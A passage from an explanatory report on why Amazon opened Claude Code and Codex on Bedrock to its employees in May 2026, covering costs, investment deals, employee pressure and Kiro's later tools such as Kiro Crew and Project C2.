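In the first week of May 2026, two months after the outages on its shopping site, Amazon opened Claude Code to all corporate employees and said Codex would follow on May 12. Jim Haughwout, the vice president for Amazon's internal developer tools, announced this in a note to staff that Business Insider obtained. Both tools would run on Bedrock, and employees could use them without separate approval.

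Codex's arrival on Bedrock on April 28 best explains the timing. It doesn't explain why Amazon also opened Claude Code to employees, since customers could already run Claude Code on Bedrock when the November memo appeared. Employee demand better explains that decision. Amazon has not published how it made either choice, so both conclusions rest mainly on the order of events.

### What ended and what did not

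The note ended the approval rule for Claude Code. An engineer who wanted to use it on the software that calculates delivery dates could now start the same day, and a team with a working prototype no longer had to wonder whether it would need to rewrite it in Kiro before release. The "Do Not Use" label on Codex must have ended too, at least for Codex on Bedrock. The plan not to support additional outside tools also ended, since Codex was one.

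An Amazon spokesperson said teams were still "primarily using" Kiro and gave the 83% figure, according to Tangermann. No published account says that Haughwout withdrew the November recommendation.

The note covered only two named products. A team that wanted Cursor or a startup's new agent was apparently no better off than in January. The permission also seems to depend on Bedrock, so it probably didn't extend to an engineer who signed in to Claude Code with a personal Anthropic subscription.

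Amazon's checks on code changes were separate from its rules on which coding tools engineers could use. If the 90-day "code safety reset" began in March, it was still in effect when the note went out. In that case, an engineer on the payment system could write a change with Claude Code without asking anyone, but would still need the extra approvals to release it.

### What running the tools through Bedrock changes

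With Bedrock, the harness still opens files and runs commands on the engineer's machine, but it sends the text to Bedrock. In the AWS guide that HKU SPACE reposted, switching Claude Code to Bedrock takes one setting, CLAUDE_CODE_USE_BEDROCK=1. In Codex, the developer similarly selects Bedrock as the provider, and Bedrock then processes all the customer's data, according to OpenAI (2026).

Amazon says companies using OpenAI's models on Bedrock can limit which staff may call a model, keep requests on a private network connection, encrypt the data and log the calls. These are the terms for customers, and Amazon's internal setup may differ. The controls largely address the objection that a coding agent sends confidential code to another company, but they don't limit what the agent does with its access.

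Bedrock also affects whose capacity Amazon's engineers use. Anthropic acknowledged in April that rapid growth had hurt reliability for its subscribers, especially at peak hours. Orosz suggested that a capacity shortage may have led Anthropic to remove Claude Code from some paid accounts. Amazon engineers on Bedrock would not depend on those subscriptions, but they would share Bedrock's capacity with more than 100,000 customers who run Claude there. They would probably add less load than it might seem, because Kiro also runs largely on Claude, and an engineer who switches to Claude Code mostly moves the same work to a different tool.

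The effect on cost is harder to judge because Amazon has not said what it pays for its own staff's use. Customers pay for Codex on Bedrock by the token, and the price of GPT-5.5 there matches OpenAI's own, according to a post by Amazon. Billing by the token can make agents expensive because the harness resends much of the conversation at every step. For the GPT-5.6 models, which reached Bedrock in July, Amazon gives a 90% discount on text the service has recently processed.

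If an agent takes 20 steps and sends 100,000 tokens at each, it sends 2 million in total. If 95% of those tokens repeat earlier text, the customer pays full price for 100,000 and a tenth of that price for the other 1.9 million. That costs as much as 290,000 tokens at full price, before counting what the model writes.

The engineers who sell Bedrock benefited most obviously. They could now practice on the setup they demonstrated to customers, and tell those customers that Amazon used it too.

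### Amazon's reason and Futurism's headlines

Haughwout wrote that Amazon was expanding the choice of tools "to help you invent more for customers", a reason that would have applied equally in November. A spokesperson later said, more specifically, that Amazon was making more tools available "now with both Claude Code and Codex running on AWS". The spokesperson also said Amazon had long believed that no single approach suits every team, which fits poorly with a memo that recommended one tool to the whole company.

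Neither statement says that Kiro was inadequate, though Futurism first headlined its article *Amazon Admits Its Flagship AI Coding Tool Isn't Good Enough* (Tangermann). Futurism later replaced that with a milder headline saying that Amazon had pushed Kiro and employees had kept asking for Claude. It also changed a line saying Amazon had admitted that badly implemented AI-generated code was related to recent outages. The new line refers to reports of AI-related downtime and says Amazon disputed them.

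Futurism added the spokesperson's statement at the end, so Amazon was evidently in touch after publication and may have asked for the other changes. Both versions include Tangermann's interpretation that the decision "does feel like a certain admission" that Kiro trails its competitors. Amazon could also have allowed the other tools because some engineers worked better with them, even if Kiro suited most of the rest.

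### The order of events

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| November 20, 2025 | Date on the AWS guide to running Claude Code on Bedrock |
| Late November 2025 | The memo recommending Kiro becomes public |
| February 2026 | The thread asking for Claude Code becomes public; Amazon agrees to invest up to $50 billion in OpenAI |
| April 2026 | Amazon agrees to invest up to $25 billion more in Anthropic |
| April 27 | OpenAI loosens its ties with Microsoft |
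| April 28 | Codex reaches Bedrock in limited preview |
| First week of May | Haughwout's note; staff get Claude Code |
| May 12 | Staff get Codex |
| June | Codex leaves preview on Bedrock |

None of the four main candidate explanations accounts by itself for both the date of the note and the choice of these two tools.

### Codex on AWS

Codex's arrival on Bedrock and Haughwout's note were at most about ten days apart. Sophia (2026), in *OpenAI brings latest AI models, Codex coding agent to Amazon Bedrock*, reported for Reuters that OpenAI had loosened its ties with Microsoft, its long-time backer, only the day before the launch. The Microsoft arrangement had probably prevented the launch until then, although Reuters does not say so.

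Amazon's staff got Codex 14 days after the preview began, and before its general release to customers. Amazon's earlier assessment of Codex had taken about six months, so either the reviewers had started again well before April, or they had mainly objected to where the model ran, an objection that Bedrock removed.

This explanation does not fully account for Claude Code, which already ran on AWS in November. If running on AWS was enough, Amazon could have approved it then. The spokesperson's "now" is accurate for the two tools together but not for Claude Code alone. Amazon may have wanted to approve both at once to avoid appearing to favor one partner, but there is no direct evidence of this.

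### Employee pressure

Before the decision, employees had asked Amazon to formally adopt Claude Code, and one thread drew about 1,500 endorsements. Amazon gave them roughly what they asked for, and Tangermann wrote that it had "succumbed" to their calls. Without strong demand, Amazon would have had little reason to support a direct competitor to Kiro.

But Amazon defended the policy when the thread became public in February, and changed it only in May. Three months is not long for a company of Amazon's size to license and connect a new tool, so the delay doesn't rule out pressure as a cause, but pressure can't explain why the change came in that particular week. The published February messages also concern Claude Code. Tangermann mentions calls for Codex but quotes none, and Cursor, which employees had been requesting since June 2025, was left out.

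### The deals with OpenAI and Anthropic

In February, Amazon announced that it would invest $15 billion in OpenAI and another $35 billion once certain conditions were met. OpenAI agreed to add $100 billion over eight years to its existing $38 billion cloud contract. In April, Amazon added $5 billion to the $8 billion it had already invested in Anthropic, with up to $20 billion more to come. Anthropic committed to spending more than $100 billion on AWS over ten years.

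These deals made the restrictions look stranger. Until February, OpenAI was mainly an Amazon customer, and telling staff not to use Codex had little downside for Amazon. Afterward, Amazon was discouraging its engineers from using a product made by a company in which it was investing billions.

However, neither announcement mentions coding tools for Amazon's own staff. The OpenAI deal gives Amazon's developers customized models, but for customer-facing applications. Amazon had also restricted Claude Code while holding a stake in Anthropic worth more than $60 billion, so ownership had not helped the tool before.

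The money from staff use would also have been trivial compared with the deals. If 50,000 engineers each used $200 of Claude a month, the total would be $120 million a year. Anthropic's commitment to AWS averages more than $10 billion a year, over 80 times as much. Amazon may have seen some publicity value in using its partners' tools, but it is hard to believe that either deal depended on that use.

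The OpenAI deal probably contributed to the reversal indirectly. OpenAI described the April launch as an expansion of its partnership with Amazon, so the deal may have helped bring Codex to Bedrock, and being on Bedrock made Codex easier for Amazon to approve.

### Fear of falling behind

Other large companies were already using Claude Code. Telecomlive reported in February that Microsoft had asked its engineers to test it, and Orosz noted in early May that Apple had accidentally revealed that it used Claude Code too. An Amazon executive who believed the engineers' claims about productivity would have had reason to worry.

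Fear of competitors could have justified either policy. Amazon already had a reputation for trailing in AI tools in November, and responded by concentrating on Kiro. Its rivals were also moving in different directions. Microsoft canceled Claude Code licenses in its Experiences and Devices division in May, citing cost, and Uber had used up its annual budget for certain AI coding tools by April, according to the Miami Herald. Tangermann thinks the decision shows how desperate AI companies are to stay competitive, but he cites nothing from inside Amazon to support this.

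A less dramatic possibility is that the November policy had improved Kiro, which Orosz saw as its purpose. By May, Kiro had been out of preview for almost six months and most engineers had tried it, so Amazon risked less by letting them choose. This would explain why Amazon could drop the restrictions while still calling Kiro its main tool. But Amazon has not given this reason, and it would be a convenient one to give afterward.

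### Kiro since May

Amazon kept investing in Kiro after the reversal. In *One year of Kiro*, a July anniversary post, Singh announced OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models in Kiro and described new web and mobile versions. Engineers who preferred OpenAI's models no longer had to leave Kiro to use them. In the autumn, Kiro added memory that lasts between sessions and local sandboxing, which confines an agent's commands to set boundaries. It also released Kiro for VS Code, according to Kiro's list of announcements.

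The biggest addition was Kiro Crew, which Amazon launched on August 4, going by the date of SiliconANGLE's *AWS launches Kiro Crew, an autonomous agentic orchestrator for 24/7 code development* (2026). It coordinates several agents that keep working while the developer is away. For example, it can investigate a fault across several projects or watch a proposed code change until its tests pass.

Kiro Crew is the public version of MeshClaw, the internal tool that some employees had used to inflate their token counts. Kiro's launch post says that three employees built it as a side project because no internal tool let them start a task and walk away. More than 39,000 Amazon "builders" adopted it in less than six months, and nearly 500 contributed to it. As with the 83% figure, the post does not define adoption. Those months also included that spring's tokenmaxxing, so some of the 39,000 may have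 adopted the tool mainly to raise their token counts.

Even so, 500 contributors is good evidence of real interest, since people can waste tokens with a tool without improving it. DeSantis and Treadwell had asked for this kind of engagement in November, and part of it came after engineers could use Claude Code and Codex.

Amazon made Kiro Crew open source. It ran on Kiro's command-line version at launch, but the post invites outsiders to connect other companies' coding tools, even where this does not fit Kiro's product strategy. Amazon took a similar approach with its Agent Toolkit, a set of instructions and connections that helps coding agents use AWS. It works with Claude Code, Codex and Kiro, according to RedMonk's *Inside the AWS Agent Toolkit with Liam Greenamyre* (2026). It also lets AWS's permission system tell a person's actions from an agent's, so a company could let an engineer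 delete an environment but refuse the same request from an agent, whichever coding tool it ran in.

At re:Invent, AWS's annual conference, on November 30, the company announced a shared version of Kiro Crew, in which agents learn from each other's successes and mistakes. It also introduced Project C2, a tool that looks for rare bugs. Wheatley (2026), in *At re:Invent, AWS accelerates agentic coding with mathematical bug-hunting tools*, describes how C2 works:

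1. A model reads the code and its documentation to work out what the program should do.
2. C2 tries to prove mathematically that the code does this in every situation.
3. If the proof fails, C2 writes a test to check that the bug is real.
4. It rates how serious the bug is and suggests a fix.

In a month, AWS used C2 to find almost 800 reproducible bugs in 22 open-source databases and storage systems, according to 智东西's *AWS连甩AI开发新品！几分钟把代码变应用* (2026). One bug C2 found, in a data store used by payment systems, could have charged customers twice. C2 analyzes existing code, so it should be useful whether an engineer wrote the code with Kiro, Claude Code or neither.

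None of this shows that Kiro has caught up. LeMagIT's *Harnais IA* (2026) described AWS in December as still trying to prove that its harness is at least as good as those of OpenAI, Anthropic and GitHub.

### What Amazon's engineers use now

Amazon does not seem to have published figures on how many of its staff use Claude Code or Codex. Doerrfeld reported on December 3 that Kiro's own engineers build with Kiro, but they would be expected to. AWS's security teams use two specialized OpenAI models to find and fix vulnerabilities, according to an August update from Amazon. This confirms that Amazon uses OpenAI's models internally, but not that its engineers have adopted Codex.

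There is also no public sign that Amazon has changed its tool policy again. Coverage of the October guidance for engineers mentions no new limits on Claude Code or Codex.

Amazon published new productivity figures at re:Invent. In its retail business, developers who added AI tools but kept their old working habits became about 10% to 30% more productive, 智东西 reported. The median team that reorganized its work around agents released code four times as often, and dozens of teams released it at least ten times as fast as in 2025. Engineers could use all three tools for much of this period, so Amazon can't credit the gains to Kiro alone.

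The smaller figure matters more for the dispute over Kiro. If adding AI tools to an unchanged routine makes a developer only 10% to 30% more productive, then switching from one good tool to another probably adds less than that.
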